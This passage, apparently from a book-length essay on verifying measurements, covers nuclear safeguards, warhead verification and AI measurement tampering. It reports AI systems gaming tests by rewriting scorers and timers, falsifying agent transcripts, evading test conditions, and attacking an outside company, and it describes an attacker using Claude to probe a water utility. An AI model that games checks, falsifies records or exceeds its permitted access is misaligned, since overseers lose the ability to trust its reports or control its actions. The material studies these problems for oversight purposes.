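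An enclosure has to reveal an attack by a government with good laboratories and plenty of time, and technology that improves enclosures also helps people open them without leaving a trace. Even a perfect enclosure would only prove that the camera took the picture. If the host replaces a container of plutonium with an identical empty one, the camera will sign a true picture of the empty container. Depending on the site, the cameras take pictures at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more. If the interval is ten minutes, an eight-minute swap might fall between two pictures, and both would look the same.

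The agency therefore combines methods that the host would have to defeat in different ways. A radiation detector may show that the new container is empty, and a seal may show that someone opened the old one. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* describes a laser scanner that maps a room in three dimensions and compares the map with earlier scans to find changes.

Inspectors also visit sites in person. In 2024 they carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. That is little more than two per site on average, although the agency visits some places far more often. The instruments monitor the sites between visits, and on each visit the inspectors can check the material, the seals and the cameras.

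### Iran after the agency lost access

All of this equipment depends on the host's permission. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted more monitoring than the IAEA normally carries out. The IAEA (2025) reported that Iran stopped implementing its commitments altogether on 23 February 2021, and in June 2022 decided to remove all the cameras and other monitoring equipment the agency had installed under the agreement. The agency lost continuity of knowledge about several matters, including how many centrifuges Iran was making.

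The IAEA carried out ordinary inspections of Iran's declared uranium almost daily until June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The agency says it then stopped all field work in the country for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement (IAEA, 2025). By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, the agency's director general told its board (IAEA, 2025). In early 2026, Newsday reported that they had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant under construction. But Iran had told the agency in a letter of 2 February that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

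A second war began on 28 February. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported in November that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had no access to other facilities. The agency could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or about 8,600 kg of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors had also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

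The agency said it was "not able to conclude" that Iran had not diverted nuclear material, but it did not say that Iran had diverted any. Other governments still have to decide what to do about 440.9 kg of uranium without knowing where it is.

New cameras would not fill the gap, because they record only what happens after they are installed. If inspectors returned and found only 400 kg of the highly enriched uranium, the missing 40.9 kg might be under rubble, or someone might have moved it during the 17 months since the June 2025 attacks. To find out which, inspectors would have to search the bombed sites and reconstruct the material's history from Iranian records, the kind of evidence that the cameras and seals were meant to make unnecessary.

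Some of Iran's complaints are about the risks inspections pose to the host. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. When the US State Department offered $20 million for information about the nuclear programme, Iran said the reward could tempt inspectors to spy. The director general replied that his inspectors would make efforts to protect confidential information. Iran may have other reasons for keeping them out, but encryption can't resolve this objection, because it can limit only what a camera sends and a government could still misuse information that inspectors obtained legitimately.

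### Information barriers

A treaty that limited nuclear warheads would make the conflict between the two demands much sharper. If a state promises to dismantle 100 warheads, inspectors need to know that the warheads are real, because the state could dismantle dummies and keep the weapons. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation that can identify them, but a detailed measurement can also reveal the mix of isotopes and something about the weapon's design, which the host won't disclose. The inspectors may come from states without nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping such states build them.

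Engineers have tried to solve this with an information barrier, a sealed box that contains the detector and a computer. The computer checks the full measurement against conditions both sides have agreed on, such as the presence of plutonium with a certain mix of isotopes, and shows only a green or a red light. British and Norwegian teams jointly developed such a device in a project that began in 2007.

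The difficulty is deciding who should supply the box. If the host builds it, a hidden switch could turn the light green for a dummy. If the inspectors build it, it could store the secret measurement for them to read later. And the host can't let the inspectors take the box away for examination once it has measured a real warhead.

Random choice helps inspectors guard against tampering. Suppose the host supplies ten identical boxes. The inspectors draw lots to pick one for the measurement and take the other nine home to pull apart. If the host has tampered with one box, the inspectors have only a 1 in 10 chance of using it on the warhead. If the host has tampered with two or more, at least one will end up in the inspectors' laboratory. The host is protected too, because none of the nine boxes that leave the country has been near a warhead.

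This works only if the inspectors can recognise tampering. A modern processor has billions of transistors, and a few extra ones that respond to a secret signal could be very hard to find. If all ten boxes contain the same altered chip, drawing lots makes no difference. Both sides may also have bought the chip from a company in a third country, in which case they have to trust that company as well as each other.

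In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser proposed a way to reduce this dependence. They built a prototype measuring device around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple II home computer. The chip has only a few thousand transistors, so people can examine it much more thoroughly than a modern processor, and its makers had no reason to sabotage a future warhead inspection. The two sides would still have to check that the chips were originals, not recent copies.

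### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a different approach in 2014, in which the inspectors' equipment never records the secret. They borrowed the idea from zero-knowledge proofs, mathematical methods for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their system checks whether the object the host wants counted is the same as a reference warhead that both sides accept as real.

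A machine sends fast neutrons through each object towards an array of detectors. The detectors have no electronics that could hide a program or a memory. They contain tiny droplets of liquid in a gel, and a neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. These bubbles alone would form a rough picture of the warhead, so the host secretly puts other bubbles into each detector beforehand to cancel the picture out.

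Suppose both sides have agreed that each detector should end up with 1,000 bubbles, and the host knows that neutrons passing through a certain part of the warhead will make about 300 bubbles in the detector behind it. The host preloads that detector with about 700. If the object is genuine, the inspectors count about 1,000 bubbles there and in every other detector, which reveals nothing about the design. If it is a dummy that lets through enough neutrons to make 400 bubbles, they count about 1,100.

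The host could try to hide the dummy by preloading 600 bubbles instead of 700. The protocol prevents this by requiring the host to prepare two sets of detectors and letting the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the other object.

| Object | Preloaded bubbles | Added by neutrons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine warhead, honest preload | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
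| Dummy, honest preload | 700 | 400 | 1,100 |
| Dummy, false preload | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Genuine warhead, false preload | 600 | 300 | 900 |

A cheating host passes a round only if the false set happens to go behind the dummy, which has a 1 in 2 chance. The chance of passing all five rounds, with new detectors, is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent.

The random variation in the counts could also reveal the secret. Neutron counts vary by about the square root of their average, so a count of 300 varies by about 17 and a count of 1,000 by about 32. If the host preloaded exactly 700 every time, inspectors who saw totals varying by only 17 could work out that 300 of the bubbles came from neutrons. The preload therefore has to vary at random as well, so that the total varies by 32 whatever the warhead contributes. This extra noise makes small differences between objects harder to detect, so the inspectors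 need more neutrons to find them.

The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations, which showed that the system could detect whether material in a test object had been removed or replaced. In 2016 Glaser, Goldston and colleagues reported an experiment at Princeton with steel and aluminium cubes in place of warhead parts. The detectors could distinguish a matching arrangement of cubes from altered ones without revealing the original pattern. The experiment is good evidence that the cancellation works with real neutrons, but the cubes are much simpler than a warhead, and a real inspection would have to work in a military facility whose host might be trying to cheat.

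Fast neutrons also pass through different isotopes of uranium in similar numbers, so a shadow picture might miss a swap of bomb-grade uranium for depleted uranium. To address this, the proposal includes measuring the neutrons that the object emits when its nuclei split. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has tested a gamma-ray method that can tell isotopes apart more directly.

Even a perfect comparison proves only that two objects match. If the reference is a dummy, every identical dummy will pass. The inspectors could pick the reference themselves from a missile on active duty, assuming the host wouldn't risk arming its missiles with dummies. They would then have to keep that warhead under seals and cameras until the measurement, which brings back the problems of enclosures and continuity of knowledge.

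Some researchers want to use similar methods to verify international agreements on AI. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six ways to check what large groups of AI chips are doing, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. As with a seismic station, one state wants to know that the other is keeping to the rules, and the other wants to protect its secrets, in this case its models and data. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced a determined attacker. It may also be harder to trust the hardware supplier than it is in warhead verification, because a device that has to keep up with the latest AI chips can't run on a processor from the 1970s.

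## AI systems inside the measurement chain

A government that falsifies a seismometer's data has something to hide, but an AI system could falsify a measurement simply because its training rewarded doing so. Developers train many of these systems by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The score depends on some measurement of the result, so if altering the measurement raises the score as much as doing the work would, training can reinforce the alteration. Researchers call it measurement tampering when an AI system changes the measurements people use to judge its work instead of achieving the result those measurements should show.

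People can also put AI into the measurement chain. Attackers may use it to learn how a plant works, and the plant's owners may use it to process their readings.

### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, described the problem through a thought experiment in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI model predicts very accurately what the cameras in a vault containing a diamond will show over the next hour. The owner asks about a plan for guarding the diamond, and the model predicts a picture with the diamond in place. The diamond may really be safe in that future, but somebody may also have tampered with the cameras or, as ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* adds, replaced the diamond with a fake.

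To predict the picture correctly in the second case, the model must in some form have predicted the tampering. Training it to report the tampering is difficult because its trainers check its answers about the diamond against the cameras, so they would reward "the diamond is safe" in both cases. A minister would have the same problem if she were using a pressure gauge to check the only adviser who knew the gauge was false.

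### The 2023 benchmark

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues turned the thought experiment into four sets of text-based test problems. Each problem has several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the measurements were supposed to reveal.

In the first collection, each example is a short computer program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault that starts with a diamond inside. One measurement tests whether something in the vault shines like a diamond, another whether something is as hard as one, and the third whether the vault's printed description includes the word "diamond". An example is a real positive if the diamond is there and all three measurements indicate one. In a fake positive, the measurements are the same but the robber has taken the diamond. He may have left an equally hard rock while other lines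 of the program falsify the shine and the description.

The second collection contains stories about an AI that must earn a certain profit. An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses the transactions, and in some stories the AI forges the evidence. Roger and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to judge what the auditor would find. In the third collection, which they call "very artificial and convoluted", the task is to determine whether a text meets a condition, given signs that other conditions can also produce. In the fourth, it is to determine whether a short program is correct, given the tests it passes. A program that should add two numbers but doubles the first will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. These weak tests involve no tampering, but they mislead the reader in the same way.

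The task was to build a detector that could tell real positives from fake ones. It could learn from a trusted set of simple, untampered examples and from a larger untrusted set that included false measurements without labeling them. Roger and colleagues measured how often the detector scored the real positive higher than the fake one in a random pair. Guessing would succeed half the time. For comparison, they trained another detector on the true answers to find the best performance anyone could expect.

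One of their techniques uses failed tampering. Suppose the robber's code falsifies the shine and hardness measurements but not the printed description, so that the contradiction shows something is wrong. The researchers searched the internal calculations of a model that had learned to predict the measurements for a signal that marked such contradictory examples. They then looked for the same signal in examples where all the measurements agreed. Unlike the residual test on a power grid, this technique might catch a falsification that keeps every reading consistent, if similar attempts have sometimes failed.

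The technique worked best on the stories but was still far from perfect, while the detector trained on the true answers, which served as the ceiling, made almost no mistakes. Simple training on the trusted set sometimes did worse than guessing on the stories. On the third collection, the technique also beat the simple methods but didn't come close to the ceiling. On the fourth, the simple methods did better than the specialised ones, and even training on the true answers didn't help much. Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about the vault programs, writing in one place that no technique came close to the ceiling and in another that four did.

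The researchers in this study created the false measurements themselves to keep the problem simple, so no AI did any tampering. *EvilGenie* (2025) later tested what AI systems do when they can cheat, by letting AI models and commercial coding assistants edit the files that tested their programs. Its researchers looked for edited files, ran extra tests that the systems had not seen, and had a language model judge each attempt. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated explicitly. The language model was very good at spotting clear cases, and the unseen tests added little.

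### Altered timers and scores

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, had already found such cases in its own tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) mostly concerns o3, an OpenAI model. When asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that returned the answer the scoring system had already calculated. It also interfered with the timing so that the program seemed to take almost no time. In another task, it altered the comparison between its answer and the correct one so that it always showed a match. In a third, it replaced the program that judged its work with one that always gave full marks.

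An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of its attempts at one large set of software tasks. It cheated in roughly 30 per cent of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, more than 43 times as often. METR suggests that the difference may be because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks, but those tasks were also harder and METR ran them differently. On one research task, o3 cheated in every attempt. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an outside test, ran one of the research tasks ten times with o3 and also classed all ten attempts as cheating.

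Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of this cheating. After one attempt, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR thinks the scenario was probably an obvious test, so o3 might behave differently if the stakes appeared real. METR knew of only one person who had cheated in a comparable way on its tasks, although it paid people more for better scores. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

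METR considered the cheating fairly harmless because it was easy to see. The programs usually failed in obvious ways, and o3 described what it was doing. But METR warned that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect.

### One model, three results

A year later, a model cheated so often that METR could not measure its ability. METR usually measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In some attempts, the model extracted information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with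 the same set-up.

| How METR counts an attempt that involved cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (the normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

How METR counts cheating can change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. If METR counts cheating as failure, the model's success rate is 30 per cent, so eight hours is beyond its 50 per cent horizon. If METR counts cheating as success, the rate is 80 per cent, and if it discards the cheating attempts, the rate is three out of five, or 60 per cent. In both of these cases, eight hours is within the horizon.

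None of the rules recovers the true value. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, which might have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. The highest figure is also an extrapolation well beyond the longest tasks METR set.

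METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, relying on the long-term trend and other test results from OpenAI. Those results are weaker evidence than METR's own test would have been, because they came from the company that made the model. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

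METR found the visible cheating reassuring in one respect, because if OpenAI's monitoring could catch this, it could probably also catch worse behaviour. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer signs of misconduct, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol already reasoned a good deal about how METR was testing it. A model that can recognise a test could pass it and behave differently afterwards, as Volkswagen's cars did.

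### What the agents at Hugging Face were looking for

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that can act on a computer, on hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which contracted Greenblatt, of Redwood Research.

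The agents already had a way to produce the answers. Because of a mistake in the exercises, many of the agents could not solve theirs as intended. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer, so they looked for a way to make a false solution appear genuine. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

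Some agents also tried to falsify the transcripts, which record what each agent did. About 7 per cent of the transcripts in the investigation contained false entries. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that all the false entries seen were small tests and easy to notice. He also says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people rather than the scorer. Their motive matters for judging the agents, but it matters less to someone who relies on the transcript, because a false entry written for a scorer can also mislead a person.

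The 7 per cent covers only the false entries that somebody recognised, and a more skilful falsification would have been less likely to be recognised. The investigators knew what kind of tampering to look for because they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. An investigator with only the record of actions would have found the tampering harder to detect.

### From software tests to physical instruments

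In all these cases, the timers, comparisons and scorers were software. None of the reports describes an AI system altering the reading of a physical instrument.

The incentive could still carry over to physical instruments. Suppose an engineer trains an AI to operate the valves on a tank and scores it on how close the pressure reading stays to 9 bar. If the AI can also rewrite the sensor's calibration table, it has two ways to earn a good score, and changing the table may be much easier than controlling the pressure. METR's cases are good reason to block the AI's access to the table, and they suggest that telling it not to change the table would be poor protection.

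Nobody could use the rates of cheating on software tasks to estimate how often an AI would falsify a reading in a water plant. The rates differed more than fortyfold between two sets of software tasks, and METR thinks the exact wording of the instructions can affect them too.

METR's reason for regarding the 2025 cases as mild doesn't apply here either. A person could often see at a glance that one of o3's programs didn't work, but a false pressure reading looks like a true one. But a false calibration table doesn't change the pressure itself, so a mechanical relief valve will still open at its set pressure. In many software tests, the score is the only thing anyone looks at.

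### Whether AI could supply knowledge of a plant

A human attacker may need only a password to falsify one reading, but to make it convincing, he must know which other readings would contradict it. If Langner is right about Natanz, the makers of Stuxnet had to know that the exhaust valves relied on their own sensors. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* calls this knowledge of the machinery "the scarce ingredient" in attacks on industry.

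The phrase is the news site's summary of *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a review by Kaspersky ICS CERT, the Russian company's industrial security team. The team writes that many recent attempts on industrial control systems look "timid, lazy, or clumsy". An exception was an attack on an Israeli food producer. The intruder set the valves of a refrigeration system so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Kaspersky's team had not expected an attacker to understand refrigeration so well. It was even more impressed by fast16, whose makers knew which calculations a weapons designer would run.

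ZionSiphon, a program written to sabotage Israeli water plants, is at the other extreme. An error in its code for recognising its target made it delete itself, and the parts for controlling equipment were incomplete. Help Net Security attributes the difference between the two Israeli cases to knowledge of the plants. That fits the unfinished parts, but the error that stopped ZionSiphon was a programming mistake that a water treatment expert could also have made. Attackers who don't need to be subtle can also manage without deep knowledge of a plant. In the 2026 controller campaign, they falsified operator displays using the manufacturers' own software.

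Kaspersky ICS CERT expects AI tools to supply the knowledge that ordinary attackers lack, perhaps soon. Its main evidence is an intrusion at the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. An unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. The security company Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to help with those about the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them attack scripts written by AI. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the data collected.

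The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office network to the systems for monitoring and controlling the plant. According to Dragos, Claude correctly identified the server as a valuable target and a route to the plant, although nobody had told it anything about industrial control. It then tried to log in with a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further.

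The two accounts differ on who took the initiative. Dragos says Claude analysed the server and looked for a way in independently. Help Net Security says the attacker had been looking for data to steal, learned of the server from Claude, and then instructed Claude to attack it. In both, the attacker learned of a target he had not been looking for.

Dragos concludes that current models give attackers no new ability to attack industrial equipment, but make the equipment easier to find for someone already in the office network. The files support the second claim well. The Monterrey case is weaker evidence for the first, since the intrusion ended at a login page, before it could test Claude's knowledge of the pumps behind it. Recognising this kind of server is much easier than knowing which readings the staff compare with one another, because the server's software has a name and a public manual,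 while much of what a falsifier needs to know about a particular plant may be written down only inside that plant, if at all.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on a simulated industrial network. Its "Cooling Tower" exercise is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model had failed to complete the exercise. The model got stuck on the parts that involved ordinary computers, so the failure revealed little about how well it understood industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had completed the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so.

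The ten attempts show that the newer version could do it but not how reliably, since the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The exercise was also easier than a real attack. AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. It is not penalised for setting off alarms, so it can finish without having to hide its actions from control-room staff. Neither this exercise nor the Monterrey case tests whether an AI could tell an attacker how to keep a plant's readings believable while something else was happening.

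### AI between the instruments and the staff

Plant owners are putting AI into the measurement chain themselves. Kaspersky ICS CERT says, without giving figures, that industrial companies are using machine-learning tools, including large public models, more often and for more kinds of tasks in their control systems. It expects attackers to exploit what these models learn about industrial plants.

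Engineers use programs called soft sensors to estimate quantities that no instrument measures, or that take a laboratory several hours to measure. A soft sensor learns from past records how the missing quantity varied with temperatures, flows and other readings, then calculates its present value from current readings. Control centres have long estimated the voltage angles in a power grid in a similar way, though they use known physical laws instead of learned patterns.

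A learned estimate is least reliable when conditions are unusual, which is when staff need it most. If a soft sensor for the tank's pressure was trained on two years of operation between 8 and 10 bar, it has no examples of the plant's other readings at 12 bar. It may report 10 because that is the highest pressure in its training data. The detectors in the 2023 benchmark similarly had to apply what they learned from simple, trusted examples to harder ones. A plant can test a soft sensor by temporarily fitting a real gauge, but only under the conditions that occur while the gauge is there.

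Another task is to filter alarms. Suppose a plant has 200 alarms a day, of which two matter, and an AI passes on 20 and suppresses the rest. Staff can give the 20 proper attention. But if the AI wrongly suppresses 5 per cent of the alarms that matter, the staff will miss one about every ten days, and nothing on the screen will show it. If they check 20 of the 180 suppressed alarms at random each day, they have a 1 in 9 chance of finding a particular alarm that was wrongly suppressed that day.

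METR used an AI model as a filter of this kind when it looked for cheating in 2025. The model flagged suspicious attempts, many of them innocent, and people reviewed them. For one set of attempts, METR compared the AI filter with a search for unusually high scores. Together they found five real cases, of which the filter missed one and the search missed two. If the two methods' mistakes were unrelated, we would expect both to have missed about one more case, but this estimate is rough because there were so few cases. METR said that it might have greatly underestimated the amount of cheating.

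AI can also summarise plant data, for example by turning a night's readings into a short report for the morning shift. Like an analyst's weekly average, a summary can mislead even if every number in it is correct. A night with an average pressure of 9 bar may have included ten minutes at 12 bar, but the summary is meant to save people from opening the stored readings that would show this.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how hard it is to keep AI systems out of the measurement chain. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days at OpenAI's offices, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as "often-unreliable". These agents were reading records that other AI agents had partly falsified, so some of the findings depend on how well they analyzed the transcripts.

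How much damage a mistake or a falsification can do depends on what the plant allows the AI to do.

| What the AI may do | Example | Where staff can still find 12 bar if the AI reports 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Compares the pressure reading with its own estimate and queries a difference | On the ordinary display, which staff still watch |
| Summarise | Writes the shift report or decides which alarms staff see | In the stored readings, if someone opens them |
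| Write | Changes a valve, an alarm limit, a calibration table or a stored record | Only on gauges and in copies that the AI can't alter |

An AI with read-only access can waste people's time with false queries, but they keep the information and control they had. If it also writes the summaries, people may act on those without looking at the readings, and open or close a valve for the wrong reason. If it can also write to the control system, it can act without them. It may then also be able to alter the evidence of its own performance, as the models in METR's tests could.

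Plant owners may give an AI more access than they intend. The server in Monterrey hosted software that could control equipment as well as monitor it. If a utility connected an AI to such a server to write reports and gave it an ordinary engineer's account, the AI could probably change settings too. A read-only account reduces the risk, as long as nobody changes the account's permissions. A one-way link offers stronger protection, because it sends data out of the control network and physically cannot send anything back. An AI outside that network could still write a misleading report about the tank, but it could not alter the tank's calibration table or the readings stored inside the plant.

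## What an independent reading is worth when other readings share software

Anyone who can write to a plant's control system, whether a person or an AI, may be able to falsify every reading on the display at once. A common reason for optimism is that nobody can falsify the plant itself. The world is in only one state at a time, so true reports about it agree. Someone who lies about the pressure in a tank must therefore make the lie fit everything else people can observe, such as the flow out of the tank and the noise of its relief valve. Even a lie that fits all of this won't stop a tank from eventually bursting if its pressure is too high.

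The world's consistency is hard to dispute. Readings from untampered instruments differ slightly because of noise, which can hide a small falsification, but a large one can't fit a complete set of true observations.

The forger only has to fit the observations that somebody makes and compares, though, and he may be able to alter most of those himself. On a power grid, he can even calculate false readings that agree with one another perfectly. How much work this takes depends on how many separate places he has to reach, and one controller may handle every gauge.

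An unsafe tank does have consequences, but they help only if they come in time and people trace them to the right cause. At Natanz, the rotors broke, and the false readings made staff look for the cause in the wrong places. Some lies have no visible consequence for the person deceived, such as the driver of a Volkswagen that ran normally while emitting 30 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

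The argument therefore works only for someone with at least one observation the falsifier can't tamper with. A simple calculation shows how much that observation can be worth.

### Two gauges behind one program

Suppose a plant has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, and an honest gauge gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time. Of 10,000 such plants, 2,000 are unsafe. Two independent gauges will both wrongly read normal at 5 of those, and both correctly read normal at 7,220 of the 8,000 safe ones. If a minister sees two normal readings, the risk that her plant is unsafe is therefore 5 in 7,225, or about 0.07 per cent.

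Now suppose both readings pass through the same software, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody has made it show "normal" regardless. The tampered software hides the danger at 200 of the unsafe plants, and honest errors hide it at four or five more. About 7,300 safe plants also show two normal readings. A plant with two normal readings therefore has about a 2.7 per cent chance of being unsafe, nearly 40 times the risk the minister would have assumed if she had thought the gauges were independent.

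More gauges behind the same software hardly help. Even if the gauges never made a mistake, the 200 unsafe plants with falsified software would still show normal readings. They would make up 200 of the 8,200 plants showing normal readings, so the risk that such a plant is unsafe cannot fall below about 2.4 per cent, however many of these gauges it has.

When gauges sometimes make mistakes, extra normal readings eventually weaken the evidence that a plant is safe. Without falsification, 50 gauges at a safe plant should still give two or three wrong readings, so 50 normal readings suggest that the software is showing "normal" whatever the gauges measure. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect in police line-ups. It assumes that 1 per cent of line-ups are so biased that each witness picks the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not. Starting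 from a 50 per cent chance of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses could raise the probability of guilt to 95 per cent. With one biased line-up in 10,000, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence of guilt than three.

| Readings, all normal | Risk if the gauges are independent | Risk with a 10 per cent chance of shared compromise |
|---|---|---|
| One on the display | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Two on the display | 0.07% | 2.7% |
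| Three on the display | 0.004% | 2.8% |
| Ten on the display | Practically zero | 3.8% |
| Fifty on the display | Practically zero | 13% |
| Two on the display and one by hand | 0.004% | 0.15% |

A careful falsifier would add an occasional wrong reading so that the readings did not look too perfect. The risk would then settle at the 2.4 per cent floor as the number of gauges grew.

The last row adds a gauge with the same 5 per cent error rate that someone reads by hand at the tank. A normal reading from it cuts the risk from 2.7 to about 0.15 per cent. Even on its own, a normal hand reading would leave a risk of 1.3 per cent, lower than any number of normal readings on the display could achieve.

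The hand reading is useful even if it might have been falsified too. If there is a separate 10 per cent chance that somebody falsified it to look normal, the risk is still only about 0.4 per cent. But that assumes the two acts of tampering are unrelated. If whoever altered the software would also have bribed the person reading the gauge, the hand reading adds very little.

The calculation also assumes that tampering is as likely at a safe plant as at an unsafe one, but a manager with something to hide has more reason to tamper. Suppose managers falsify the software at half of the unsafe plants and none of the safe ones, which is still 10 per cent of all plants. Two normal readings then leave a risk of about 12 per cent, and a normal hand reading lowers it to 0.7 per cent.

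### The value of a reading that could change the decision

To put a price on the hand reading, suppose that leaving an unsafe plant open costs 1,000 million on average and closing any plant costs 50 million. The minister should close the plant if the risk that it is unsafe is above 5 per cent. With two normal readings the risk is 2.7 per cent, so she keeps it open, at an expected loss of about 27 million.

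If she sends someone to read the hand gauge, there is about a 93 per cent chance it will read normal, in which case she can leave the plant open with little worry. If it reads high, the risk rises to about 35 per cent and she closes the plant. Allowing for both results, her expected loss falls to about 5 million, so the hand reading is worth about 22 million.

If she had ruled out tampering, she would have thought the same reading worthless. She would have put the risk at 0.07 per cent beforehand and only 1.3 per cent after a high hand reading, so she would have kept the plant open whether or not the reading was high. If it was high, she would probably have blamed the hand gauge.

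A third gauge behind the shared software is worthless to her because she would keep the plant open whatever it read. If it reads normal, the risk is 2.8 per cent. If it reads high, the risk falls to 1.3 per cent, because the software evidently isn't forcing every reading to normal, so the two normal readings are probably genuine and outweigh the high one.

Nobody could measure the 10 per cent chance of tampering in advance, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If the chance were 1 per cent, two normal readings would leave a risk of 0.34 per cent, five times the figure for independent gauges. A high hand reading would still raise the risk to about 6 per cent, enough to close the plant.

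### Random checks

Hand readings work best when taken at random times, because a falsifier can't prepare for them. If 2 per cent of the readings on a display are false, 50 random checks have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one false reading (1 − 0.98^50). A 95 per cent chance takes 149 checks.

If the falsifier can predict the checks, they will find nothing, whether there are 50 or 5,000. The figures also assume that the hand gauge is never wrong. If it had a 5 per cent error rate, 50 checks would produce two or three disagreements caused by gauge error for each one caused by falsification, so staff would have to repeat a suspicious reading before accusing anybody.

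When a monitoring timetable is public, pollution can rise on the days nobody is measuring. Many American air monitoring stations run only once every three, six or twelve days, and the EPA used to publish the schedule online. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Zou used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days under the six-day schedule. The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days, and the difference came mainly from periods when a city was at high risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments played a part.

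The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) later found a similar pattern. Fine-particle pollution was about 9 per cent higher on average when stations on the three-day schedule were offline. Of the stations with worse air on their offline days, 18 per cent would have gone from meeting the standard to failing it if those days had counted.

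Pollution was also about 4 per cent higher around stations meant to run every day when they were offline, which a published timetable can't explain. The inspectors noted that state and local agencies could switch off a monitor when they expected bad air, but a monitor might also break down more often in bad conditions. The inspectors did not find malice at any particular site.

The EPA agreed to give the timetable only to monitoring agencies and their laboratories, and to screen stations against other measurements. Secrecy should make it harder for a factory to time its emissions. But an agency that wants a good result still has the timetable, so comparison with other measurements matters more in that case.

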